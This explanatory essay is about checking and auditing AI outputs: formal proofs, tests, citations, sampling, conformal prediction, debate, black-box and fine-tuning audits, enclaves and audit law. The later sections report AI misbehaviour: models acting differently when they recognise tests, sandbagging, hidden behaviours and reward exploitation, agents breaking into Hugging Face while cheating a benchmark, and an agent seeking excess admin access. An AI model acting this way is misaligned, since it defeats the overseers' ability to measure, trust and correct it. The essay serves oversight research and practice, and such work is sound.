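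Even when the statement is right, the Lean proof may differ from the written one. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrate this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true because the expression equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof that used (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead and asked for the same argument in Lean, but Astra returned a correct proof with the right factors. Anyone who saw only that Lean accepted the file might conclude that the original argument was sound.

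Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's best-known result, its September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. To bound a function, the paper uses four more derivatives of the input than of the output, while the closest Lean theorem needs five, so Lean verified a weaker claim than the printed one. They don't claim the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Still, a mathematician who used the printed bound in other work would be relying on a claim that Lean hadn't checked.

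Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program can resolve the ambiguities in every possible mathematical text. But a competent reader can usually tell whether nine particular lines state a particular theorem.

None of this helps when the provider keeps the output secret. In late October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved the mathematical existence of Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, but it withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The clinic has a different problem, because nobody can write "this reply is safe for this patient" as a theorem. The nurse therefore needs checks that require less precision.

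### Software tests

A software test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with an answer that someone worked out beforehand. Suppose the clinic asks the model to write a program that calculates a child's paracetamol dose from body weight. A pharmacist can work out the doses for twenty weights by hand and require the program to match them all, without reading any code. But a program that passes may still mishandle an unusual input, such as a weight in pounds or a blank field.

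A small set of tests can miss many errors. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023), Jiawei Liu and colleagues gave a popular set of programming problems 80 times as many tests, and models' pass rates fell by up to 28.9%. Those models are old, but the same thing can happen with any lightly tested program. The expected answers also have to come from outside the model, which isn't the case when coding agents write tests for their own code.

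### Cited sources

Quattrociocchi and colleagues point out that a language model gives readers one finished answer, whereas a search engine returns documents for them to judge. Developers add citations so that readers again have documents to judge.

Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026) argue in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* that citations alone are not enough. They say users must be able to confirm that a source supports the specific claim, see why the system selected it, and contest the output when it doesn't fit. They offer this as a principle and don't specify how much of each a given setting requires. Current systems often cite sources that don't support the claim, which is the easiest of these problems to measure.

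*OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,863 citations that AI agents gave for claims about biomedical research. Only 0.7% of the references were invented, but 15.9% of the real ones did not support the claim. A language model judged support from titles and abstracts, so it may have missed support deeper in an article. A program that only checked whether each reference exists would have passed nearly all of the references.

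Results vary widely across other tests. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark in which the cited page supported the claim 78% of the time for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. On a harder benchmark from 2026, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) compared 14 models and found that their links consistently worked and led to relevant pages, but factual accuracy was the weakest point for every provider. Accuracy fell when the models searched more, so a long list of sources is not a good reason to trust an answer.

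The clinic could reduce the work by requiring an exact quotation from the record or an approved leaflet for every medical claim. Ordinary software can confirm that the quoted words appear in the source, leaving the nurse to judge whether they support the claim. But the ibuprofen draft would pass if it quoted a genuine leaflet saying that ibuprofen relieves back pain, because checking citations doesn't detect the omission that makes the draft dangerous.

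### Records, measurements and experts

To catch an omission, a check has to use the patient's record as well as the draft. A program can pick out every drug named in the draft and look up each one in a table of interactions against every drug on the patient's medication list. If the draft names ibuprofen and the patient takes a blood thinner, the program issues a warning whatever else the draft says. The program must fetch the medication list from the record itself, not from the extracts the model received.

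Medical records also have gaps. A patient may take supermarket aspirin that nobody has entered in her record, and a new measurement can be better than the recorded one. If a draft reply tells her that her blood pressure is under control, a home reading tests this directly, but someone has to take it before the reply goes out.

Other claims, such as whether a patient's tiredness can wait a week, can't be looked up, and only an expert can judge them. Judging them can take nearly as much effort as doing the work. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, went through thirty of OpenAI's manuscripts in his field. He considered seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that a senior mathematician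 found a paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected it.

Experts also notice faults that a stronger check doesn't cover. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August, included a Lean certificate for each of its ten results. Specialists told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

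### How many outputs to check

When an expert is too expensive to check every output, the overseer can check a random sample. If a share p of all outputs is faulty, one random output is sound with probability 1 − p, and n of them are all sound with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Therefore:

chance of seeing at least one error = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

To have a 95% chance of including at least one faulty output, a random sample must contain at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) outputs, where p is the proportion that are faulty. That is 299 outputs if 1% are faulty and 2,995 if 0.1% are. The nurse needs three and a half minutes to compare each draft with the full record, so the smaller sample takes about 17 hours and the larger about 175.

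The same formula gives an upper limit on the error rate when a sample contains no errors. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ to 0.05 and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. If the true error rate were higher than this, a sample without errors would turn up less than 5% of the time. So if the managers check 500 random drafts and find none harmful, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.6%. At 100 drafts a day, there could still be three harmful drafts a week.

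This assumes that the checker never misses a harmful draft. If the checker catches only 60% of them, as the nurse does when she reads closely, the bound rises to 5/n, or 1% for 500 clean drafts.

Errors that occur together weaken the evidence much more. Suppose the managers check 300 drafts, 20 from each of 15 days, and the link to the medication list either works all day or fails all day. They have really observed the link 15 times, and a clean sample shows only that it fails on fewer than about 18% of days. Survey statisticians correct for this with

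effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

where m is the number of drafts in each batch and ρ measures how alike the drafts in a batch are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With ρ at 1, the 300 drafts count as 15. With ρ at 0.2 they count as about 62, for a bound of roughly 5%. Picking the 300 drafts from 300 different days would mostly solve the problem.

A low average error rate can also hide a high rate in a group for whom errors are dangerous. If 2% of messages come from patients on blood thinners, a random sample of 500 drafts contains about ten of them, and finding no errors in those ten is compatible with an error rate of up to 26% in that group. The managers should therefore sample risky groups separately and more heavily.

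The bound applies only to the kind of draft that the managers sampled. They have to start counting again when the provider updates the model or when new kinds of questions come in, such as those about cough medicine in winter. Selection causes a similar problem. OpenAI's model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and the manuscripts cover 372 of them. An expert who checked every manuscript would still not know how the model does on a typical problem. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the failures too.

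### Abstention and conformal prediction

Checking a sample of drafts shows how often the tool fails, but not whether a particular draft is wrong. To catch likely errors in individual drafts, the clinic can use an abstention threshold. The software gives each draft a confidence score, and if the score is too low, it withholds the draft and the nurse writes the reply. With a closed model, the software could base the score on how many of ten drafts for the same message give the same advice. A high score doesn't guarantee that the advice is right, since all ten drafts could wrongly recommend ibuprofen.

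A threshold that someone picks by feel comes with no promise about errors. Conformal prediction, a method that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, uses past cases with known answers to set a threshold that does. Suppose the model also sorts messages into routine, same-day and emergency, and doctors have already sorted 99 past messages. For each of these, the software calculates a misfit score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the doctors' category. It ranks the 99 scores and, for a 90% guarantee, takes the 90th smallest as the cut-off. For a new message, it lists every category whose misfit score is no higher than the cut-off. In general, with n past cases and a permitted error rate α, the cut-off is the score at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and

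1 − α ≤ P(the list contains the right category) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

The upper limit also requires that no two scores are equal. With 99 past messages, the list contains the right category between 90% and 91% of the time.

The proof assumes that the new message and the old ones are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which the 100 messages might have arrived is equally probable. The new message's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90% probability of being among the lowest 90. This holds regardless of how the model works or how good it is, but a bad model produces long lists.

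If the list contains one category, the software can file the message, and if it contains several, the software passes the message to the nurse. But the 90% applies to all messages together. If 60 of 100 messages get a single category and all ten errors are among them, the software would be wrong about one in six of the messages it filed by itself. The guarantee is also an average over patients, so it could hold for the clinic as a whole while failing badly for people with kidney disease. A change of season or an unannounced model update breaks exchangeability, and the guarantee no longer applies.

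The same counting can set a threshold for withholding harmful drafts. The managers would take 99 past drafts known to be harmful, rank them by the software's suspicion score from lowest to highest, and withhold any new draft that scores at least as high as the fifth. At most 5% of new harmful drafts would get through. But real harmful drafts may be too rare for the managers to collect 99, and planted ones might not resemble them closely enough to be used instead. If the score didn't distinguish harmful drafts from sound ones, the 5% limit would still hold, but the software would also withhold about 95% of the sound drafts.

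*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto, 2024) adapted the method to free text. The software splits an answer into claims, scores each one, and deletes those below a threshold, which is chosen so that the remaining claims are all correct with a probability of 80% to 90%. Most of the text usually remained. However, deleting doubtful claims would not add the warning missing from the ibuprofen draft.

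### Reviewing with a second model

Reviewers may recognise a fault they couldn't find themselves, so a critique model lists suspected faults in another model's output for a person to check. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a critique model on code containing bugs that contractors had inserted and described. It caught more bugs than people paid to review code, and raters preferred its critiques to human ones for 63% of naturally occurring errors. It also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the model reported fewer of these than it did alone and caught about as many real bugs.

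A critique is most useful when it points to a specific passage to check. Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra whether a lemma in the Navier–Stokes paper matched its Lean version. In under four minutes, it found an extra derivative and cited the lines of code, which a mathematician can read. When a mathematician writing in Information Age asked GPT-5.6 Sol about OpenAI's October results, the answer was that at least one of them was "a serious hallucination". A reader can't tell whether such a verdict is a false alarm without a specific fault to examine.

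Models can also judge outputs with a simple yes or no. *Beyond Compilation* tested translations with two judges from different model families and accepted a translation only if both approved. In a random audit, the result matched the majority verdict of human raters in 91.5% of cases, and most of the mistakes were rejections of good translations. The 83% figure for the newest models is less certain, because one of the judges, GPT-5.2, is older than the models it graded and may have missed errors too subtle for it to detect.

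*AI Safety via Debate* (2018), by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, proposes having two models defend opposing answers before a human judge who couldn't settle the question alone. Each model attacks the weakest step in the other's case until the dispute narrows to one point that the judge can check. The proposal assumes that defending a falsehood is harder than exposing one. In an idealised version, a judge with limited computing time can verify answers to any problem in the class NP with one adviser. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can verify answers to any problem in PSPACE, which is probably a far larger class.

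Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) tested debate with questions about stories that the judges had not read. The debaters had the text and could quote it, and software marked genuine quotations. Human judges answered 88% of the questions correctly, compared with 60% without a debate, and language-model judges improved from 48% to 76%. The marked quotations gave judges an independent check, so the result doesn't show that argument alone would be enough. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) found that debate helped model judges in tasks of this kind, but results were mixed when the debaters had no text hidden from the judge. Beth Barnes and Christiano had described a deeper problem in 2020, which is that a dishonest debater can build an argument so long that the honest one knows it is wrong but can't find the faulty step.

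### Errors that both models share

A second model is a weak check on errors it would make itself. Most providers train on much of the same web text, so their models are likely to make some of the same factual errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

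Suppose 20 of 1,000 drafts are harmful and a second model misses a fifth of harmful drafts. If its misses were unrelated to those of other checkers, three such models in a row would let through 0.16 drafts per thousand, or about one in 6,000. Now suppose half of the harmful drafts come from a mistake that all the models share. For k checkers,

harmful drafts left = N · p · (s + (1 − s) · mᵏ)

where N is the number of drafts, p the share that are harmful, s the share of those that come from the common mistake, and m the chance that a checker misses any other. One checker leaves 12 harmful drafts per thousand, and three leave just over 10. Further checkers of the same kind can't bring the number below 10, and their agreement would make the managers more confident in exactly the drafts that are wrong.

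The clinic can reduce s by giving the second model different information. If the drafting model saw only extracts that left out the medication list, a checker that reads the full list won't be misled by the same omission. Both models could still recommend ibuprofen for back pain by default, and the interaction table is the better check for that error.

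## Testing and auditing a model from outside

The clinic can use an interaction table or a second model to check drafts one at a time. Before buying the tool, and again whenever the provider updates it, the managers also need to know how it will behave on future messages. They can hire an outside auditor to test it, but the auditor usually gets only black-box access to a closed model.

### A black-box test of the clinic's tool

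Auditors start by naming a risk, such as the tool telling patients they can take a drug that is dangerous with one they already take. But auditors can only name risks they have thought of. The provider may know of others from its own tests or other customers' complaints, and it doesn't have to tell the auditors.

Next he writes test cases, each with an invented message, a matching patient record, and a pharmacist's note of what a safe reply must contain. He wants to focus on drugs that the training data cover badly, but he can't see the data, so he guesses and picks common drugs.

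The tester then runs each case several times, because the model's replies vary. He should send the cases through the clinic's own software, or he won't notice a broken link to the medication list. He can't see the instructions that the provider adds to each request, and he may not know which version of the model is answering. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a black-box auditor also can't test a system's parts separately. If a filter blocks dangerous drafts, he sees only refusals and can't tell how often the model would have done harm without it.

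A pharmacist or a second model scores the replies, and the scoring can be wrong. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems. At least 59.4% of the 138 had tests that rejected correct solutions.

Finally, the auditor infers how the tool will behave in use. If 2 of 400 replies were dangerous, he can tell the managers to expect about one dangerous reply in 200 only if real messages resemble his test cases, the model had not seen those cases before, and it behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make test results informative beyond the settings tested.

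Black-box tests still have an advantage over documents and explanations. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit, because the auditor observes the actual system and can query it as often as necessary. A provider's description of its safety training might be out of date or too flattering, but a dangerous reply to a test message shows that the product can produce one.

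### Coverage

The error bounds from random sampling apply only to the kind of input the auditor sampled, and the auditor can sample very little of what patients might write. If the clinic's patients take 1,000 different drugs, there are 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 possible pairs. A pharmacist might cut these to 300 pairs known to be dangerous. But the reply also depends on how the patient phrases the question, so testing each pair with four phrasings in each of five languages takes 6,000 cases. Varying the rest of the record would add more.

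Casper and colleagues note that no finite number of queries can guarantee how a black-box system will behave unless the auditor makes further assumptions about it. For ordinary errors, an auditor can reasonably assume that similar messages get similar replies. Data poisoning breaks that assumption, because a planted behaviour may appear only when a message contains one particular phrase.

Tests cover less of a system's behavior as the system does more. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that each step from a model to a whole system to several interacting agents adds sources of variation to the result. A tool that drafts replies is fairly easy to test thoroughly, but one that also books appointments and orders blood tests can go wrong through a sequence of actions that were each harmless in the audit.

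### Overlap between training and test data

A model that has seen a test question in training may reproduce the answer without being able to solve similar questions. Suppose a share s of the test questions was in the training data, and the model gets all of those right. If its accuracy on new questions is a, then

measured accuracy = s + (1 − s) · a

If 40% of the test questions were in the training data, and the model answers all of those and 90% of the others correctly, it scores 94%. Its error rate is then 6% on the test but 10% on new questions. The auditor can't correct for this without knowing what share of the test was in the training data, and Wan and colleagues found that no company in their index adequately disclosed it.

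OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, one of the tests that the industry relies on most, and found that leading models had seen some of its problems in training. The company concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

The clinic's auditor can write new questions instead of using published ones. But he has to run them on the provider's servers, and unless the contract forbids it, the provider might keep them and train on them. If he reuses the questions, his second audit could then be less reliable than his first. To reduce this risk, he can save some questions for later audits, or change the drugs and patients in them each time.

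### Models that recognise a test

A test can also fail because the model responds differently when its inputs look like a test. Invented records tend to be tidier than real ones, and an auditor's messages contain far more traps than ordinary messages do. Models are also trained on a lot of text about how people test AI systems.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, worked with OpenAI to study whether models recognise when they are being tested, in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). The researchers gave OpenAI's reasoning models artificial tasks that offered an opportunity to act covertly, for instance by withholding information or secretly breaking a rule, and looked in the chain of thought for signs that the model took the task for a test. The rate of such signs rose from 2% to 20.6% with further training. The researchers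 also found evidence that this recognition affects behaviour, with models acting covertly less often when their reasoning treated the task as a test than when it did not.

Soon afterwards, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had remarked on being tested in about 13% of its conversations with an automated tester. The two figures are not comparable because the tasks differed, and newer models have since replaced both of those tested. Both figures also cover only what the models wrote down. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, or mistake a real task for a test. The clinic's auditor, who sees only finished drafts, couldn't produce either figure.

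Recognizing a test probably matters little for gaps in a model's knowledge, since a model that has never learned about a drug interaction can't warn about it even if it knows it is being watched. Recognition matters more for things the model can do or refrain from doing, such as flattering a patient, cutting corners or breaking a rule. In an extreme case this summer, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

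### What further access adds

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors need more than black-box access when the stakes are high. They distinguish several kinds of access, which would give the clinic's auditor different things:

| Access | What the auditor receives | What he could do for the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible token | See that a draft with a warning was only slightly more probable than one without |
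| White-box | Parameters, internal activity and the ability to train the model further | Search systematically for inputs that make the model fail |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, code, training data, results of the provider's own tests | Find out which drug questions the provider never tested |

White-box access helps auditors find failures because they can calculate the gradient, which shows how a small change to the input would change the output. They can follow the gradient towards a harmful answer instead of trying messages at random. The resulting inputs often look like gibberish, so a person would be very unlikely to think of them. Auditors of closed models can use this method to some extent by developing an attack on an open-weight model and then trying it on the closed one.

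Access to the internal activity may also provide evidence that a fault is absent. In Casper and colleagues' example, an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to users' political views. With black-box access, he can only collect conversations in which it doesn't. White-box access also lets him train a classifier to detect from the internal activity whether the user has revealed a conservative or a liberal view. If the classifier fails, the internal activity probably doesn't reflect the difference, and the model is unlikely to act on it. However, the classifier might also fail because it isn't good enough to detect the difference.

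Further training, or fine-tuning, can expose abilities that a provider tried to remove, because safety training often suppresses an ability without erasing it. A few new examples may bring it back. An auditor who has the provider's own test results doesn't have to repeat those tests and can test what they left out.

### Audits of models with known flaws

Researchers can test whether extra access helps in practice by planting a flaw in a model and asking auditors to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) did this with four teams and a model trained to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers. The three teams that could inspect the parameters and the training data found the hidden objective, but the team with only black-box access did not.

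A much larger comparison, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), had different results. The researchers made 56 versions of an open-weight model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it was trained not to admit. The behaviours included constant flattery and giving only positive feedback to people who said they were researchers at Anthropic. An AI agent audited each model by questioning it and submitting ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers ran 16 audits of each model with each set of tools.

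With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. It did best, at 58.0%, when a helper model wrote many varied passages for the target to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format. White-box tools raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% in the group of models that was easiest to audit. But the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone on models that had received the stronger training against confessing.

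The agent often failed to use the evidence it had. One white-box tool pushed the model's internal activity towards honesty, but the model then reported faults it didn't have. The agent followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%. In other runs, a tool showed internal activity related to the format of programming competitions, but the agent never worked out that the model was writing the expected test answers into its code instead of solving the problems.

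These results weaken the claim that more access makes an audit better, at least for an auditor who can't interpret what he gets. They don't refute Casper and colleagues, because the agent ran on a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and could not fine-tune the target or search its training data. The best black-box tools need control over the exact text that enters the model, which many providers of closed models don't give their customers, so the clinic's auditor might be limited to ordinary chat.

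Fine-tuning did better in an experiment by the UK AI Security Institute and partners on sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). A regulator would worry if a model hid its ability to help make a weapon. One team prepared five models. Two performed badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest, but the team gave them odd habits, such as piling up double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

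The auditing team had 160 person-hours to find the two sandbaggers among the five models by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and probing the models' internal activity. It missed one sandbagger and accused all three honest models, so it judged one of the five correctly. The team then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models on up to 16 worked answers. It found the sandbagger it had missed, but still judged only two of the five models correctly.

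Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the sandbagging models' full performance. One example can hardly teach a model a subject, so a large improvement suggests that the model already had the ability. But some models that weren't sandbagging improved too, so the auditors couldn't treat improvement as proof of sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging before they measure a model's abilities, whether or not anyone can detect it. They caution that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that hide an ability without being deliberately trained to.

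*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) extends the idea to hidden behaviours in general. Fine-tuning a limited number of parameters on a small, fixed set of examples revealed planted behaviours, even though the auditor did not know what triggered them. That would address the worst coverage problem, the secret phrase that nobody thinks to test. The result comes from controlled settings, and the researchers have yet to compare the method with other ways of auditing. Still, if a provider will grant only one thing beyond black-box access, permission to fine-tune a copy of the model looks like a good choice, because the provider can allow this without handing over the parameters.

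### Auditing a model that stays secret

Providers object that auditors could leak the model or the data. Casper and colleagues describe three ways to reduce this risk, which other industries already use in some form.

The simplest way to protect a company's secrets during an audit is a contract. Financial auditors see confidential accounts under agreements that forbid them to disclose or trade on what they learn, with penalties if they do. A second way is to have auditors inspect confidential material on site. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities, and an AI company could similarly have auditors work at its offices on computers from which they can't copy anything.

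The third is remote access through software that runs the auditor's analysis on the real model and returns only the results. The auditor could develop the analysis on a mock model first. Such software is hard to design because some results reveal more than they appear to. For instance, the auditor could reconstruct the model's parameters from certain combinations of parameters and internal activity. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest a procedure for settling disputes over individual requests.

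All three arrangements protect the provider, but in the first two the auditor may have to trust that the company has set up the right model, and in the third the company could also read the auditor's questions. A hardware enclave, a sealed part of a processor whose contents the machine's operator can't read, could protect both sides. The procedure is roughly as follows:

1. The provider and the auditor agree on the program that will run the test and on which results may leave the enclave.
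2. The processor computes a digital fingerprint of the program it has loaded and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. This signed statement is called an attestation.
3. Both sides check the fingerprint. The provider then releases the key to its encrypted model, and the auditor releases the key to the encrypted test questions.
4. The program runs the test inside the enclave and releases only the agreed results.

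The provider never sees the questions, so it can't train on them, and the auditor never sees the parameters. If the program also fingerprints the model, and the version serving the clinic runs in an enclave too, the clinic could later check that it is using the model the auditor tested.

Demonstrations so far have been small. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried the approach with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, using the old public model GPT-2 as a stand-in for a secret one. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Christoph Schnabl and colleagues at Cambridge ran standard tests on Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, inside an enclave. Neither demonstration shows that a provider could audit its largest model this way at a reasonable cost.

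Enclaves can also be broken. TEE.fail, an attack published in October 2025, used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from current Intel and AMD enclaves, including some keys that sign attestations. The attacker needs physical access to the machine, which a provider has if the audit runs in its own data centre. A neutral party could host the machine instead.

Cryptography offers an alternative that doesn't need special hardware. Tobin South and colleagues (2024) used zero-knowledge proofs to show that a model with specific parameters had achieved a given score on a test, without revealing the parameters. Producing such a proof takes far more computation than running the test, so it is probably impractical for the largest models now.

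### Who must or may audit

The Illinois *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, is the first American law to require outside audits of AI developers. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, for most of the duties, have annual revenue above $500 million. From 2028 they must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have complied with it and with the related disclosure duties.

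The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents that the developer publishes, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on site and may restrict note-taking and copying. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026).

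These audits examine a company's conduct more than its model. According to Mondaq, auditors distinguish between a control's design, its implementation and evidence that it worked. An auditor in Illinois might read that a developer reviews test results before each release, confirm that somebody has the authority to stop a release, and look for records of the review affecting one. The developer could pass the audit even if its tests were poor. The clinic would also learn little from the audit, because the law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

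TechNet, an industry group, objected that private auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements without national standards. Daniel Didech, who sponsored the bill in the House, answered that specialist firms and the large accounting firms could do the work, as CBS News reported in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. Both may be right, since an accounting firm can check whether a company followed its own procedures even without an agreed way to test for sandbagging.

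Californian legislators have considered two other approaches. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let state-approved private bodies certify developers, giving certified developers a defence in court if their models did harm. AB 1405 would have required auditors to enrol with the state and given the public a way to report their misconduct. When Illinois passed its law, Latham & Watkins found no equivalent to the law's audit requirement in California or New York law.

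In the European Union, a regulator can do the testing. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to use its AI Act powers over general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a provider, and if these are insufficient, or if it suspects a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through the provider's interface or other technical means, including access to the source code, and can fine a provider that refuses. These powers would allow nearly everything on Casper and colleagues' list, but the Commission can choose whether to use them, whereas the Illinois audits take place every year.

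On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed a voluntary White House document that includes working with an independent external auditor or evaluator.

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first partner for embedded evaluation. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, so they can observe a model's training, follow decisions about its release and talk to staff. They could learn of a problem months before an outside tester saw the model. Anthropic concedes that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators may see or how they should report it. OpenAI said in October that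 it was still finalising contracts with its assessors.

### The independence of auditors

An auditor who depends on a company for fees or access has a reason not to displease it. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for safety evaluations. On the day the two firms announced their partnership, more than 100 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter setting out minimum conditions for an evaluator's independence. The conditions, quoted in the Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, are that AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, that an evaluator should not have other significant business with them, and that no payment should depend on the findings. Accenture seems to fail the second condition, since Tom's Guide notes that it already runs a joint business group with Anthropic.

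The Illinois law includes part of this remedy. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's result. It is less clear whether a joint business group counts as a financial interest. The developer still chooses its auditor and can choose a different one the next year.

Funding from sources other than the audited companies would help auditors stay independent. Anthropic says that in the long run, the money should come from a common pool or from governments. It is also negotiating with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and would take part at its own expense. METR accepts no money from AI companies or their executives, but critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The field is so small that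 most people with the necessary skills have worked with or for someone they might have to audit. Casper and colleagues point to American financial auditing, where auditors register with a public board, follow common standards and face legal limits on conflicts of interest. Those rules took decades to develop, and they depend on having more auditors than AI has now.

Independent funding doesn't help if the company controls what the evaluator learns. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it said were violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account. Whoever is right,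 an evaluator who relies on conversations with staff will learn less if the staff think talking is risky. An agreement on embedded evaluation should therefore at least state what employees may tell the evaluator without asking permission.

Casper and colleagues also want auditors to disclose what access they had and which methods they used. This places little burden on the company and lets readers recognise a weak audit. The Illinois reports will have to describe the auditor's methods and the kind of information reviewed, although the developer may redact trade secrets. A hospital group choosing a model could then distinguish an audit that included fine-tuning and training records from one that used only a few thousand prompts.

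## Limiting, recording and stopping what a system does

Even a thorough audit misses some faults, so the clinic also has to limit the damage a fault could cause. It can do this without knowing the model's parameters or training data, because a model acts only through the connections that people give it. If the drafting tool can only read extracts from one patient's record and write into a draft box, no error can make it cancel an appointment, because it has no connection to the calendar.

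The limit works only if the overseer knows every route out of the system, including routes through other software and other people. The system cannot send the ibuprofen draft directly to the patient, but the draft reaches her as soon as the nurse presses "send".

Limits matter most for agents, which carry out a task through a series of actions with tools. An organisation can control an agent in six ways, listed here in the order of use:

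| Control | Input | Trigger | Who acts | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least permission | A list of the data, tools and accounts the task needs | Set-up, and any change to the task | The administrator who issues accounts | Access is too wide, or an indirect route is missing from the list |
| Approval | The proposed action and its likely effect | A step that is hard to undo | Someone who can judge the step and refuse it | The person approves out of habit |
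| Action record | Time, account, target and result | Every action | An investigator | Nobody reads it until much later |
| Automatic alert | New entries in the record | A crossed limit or an unusual pattern | The responder on duty | The responder decides it is harmless |
| Suspension | An alert, a complaint or a failed check | A rule agreed in advance | Anyone on duty who has the authority | A copy or an account keeps working |
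| Reversal | The state of things before the action | A confirmed bad action | The owner of the affected system | The effects have already spread |

### Least permission

Under the principle of least privilege, an administrator gives a system only the access its task needs, and only for as long as the task lasts. The principle is much older than AI agents. *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, a SANS Internet Storm Center commentary on the July attack on Hugging Face, argues that AI doesn't change the remedy, which is still least privilege, short-lived credentials (the passwords and digital keys that let software in), and monitoring of the accounts that software uses.

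People tend to grant too much access because narrow permissions take work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing, which confines a coding agent's tools to an isolated environment, as safe but high-maintenance because someone has to configure each new capability. Agents can also try to use more access than a task needs. When someone at Anthropic told Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, it tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account, and an automated check blocked the attempt.

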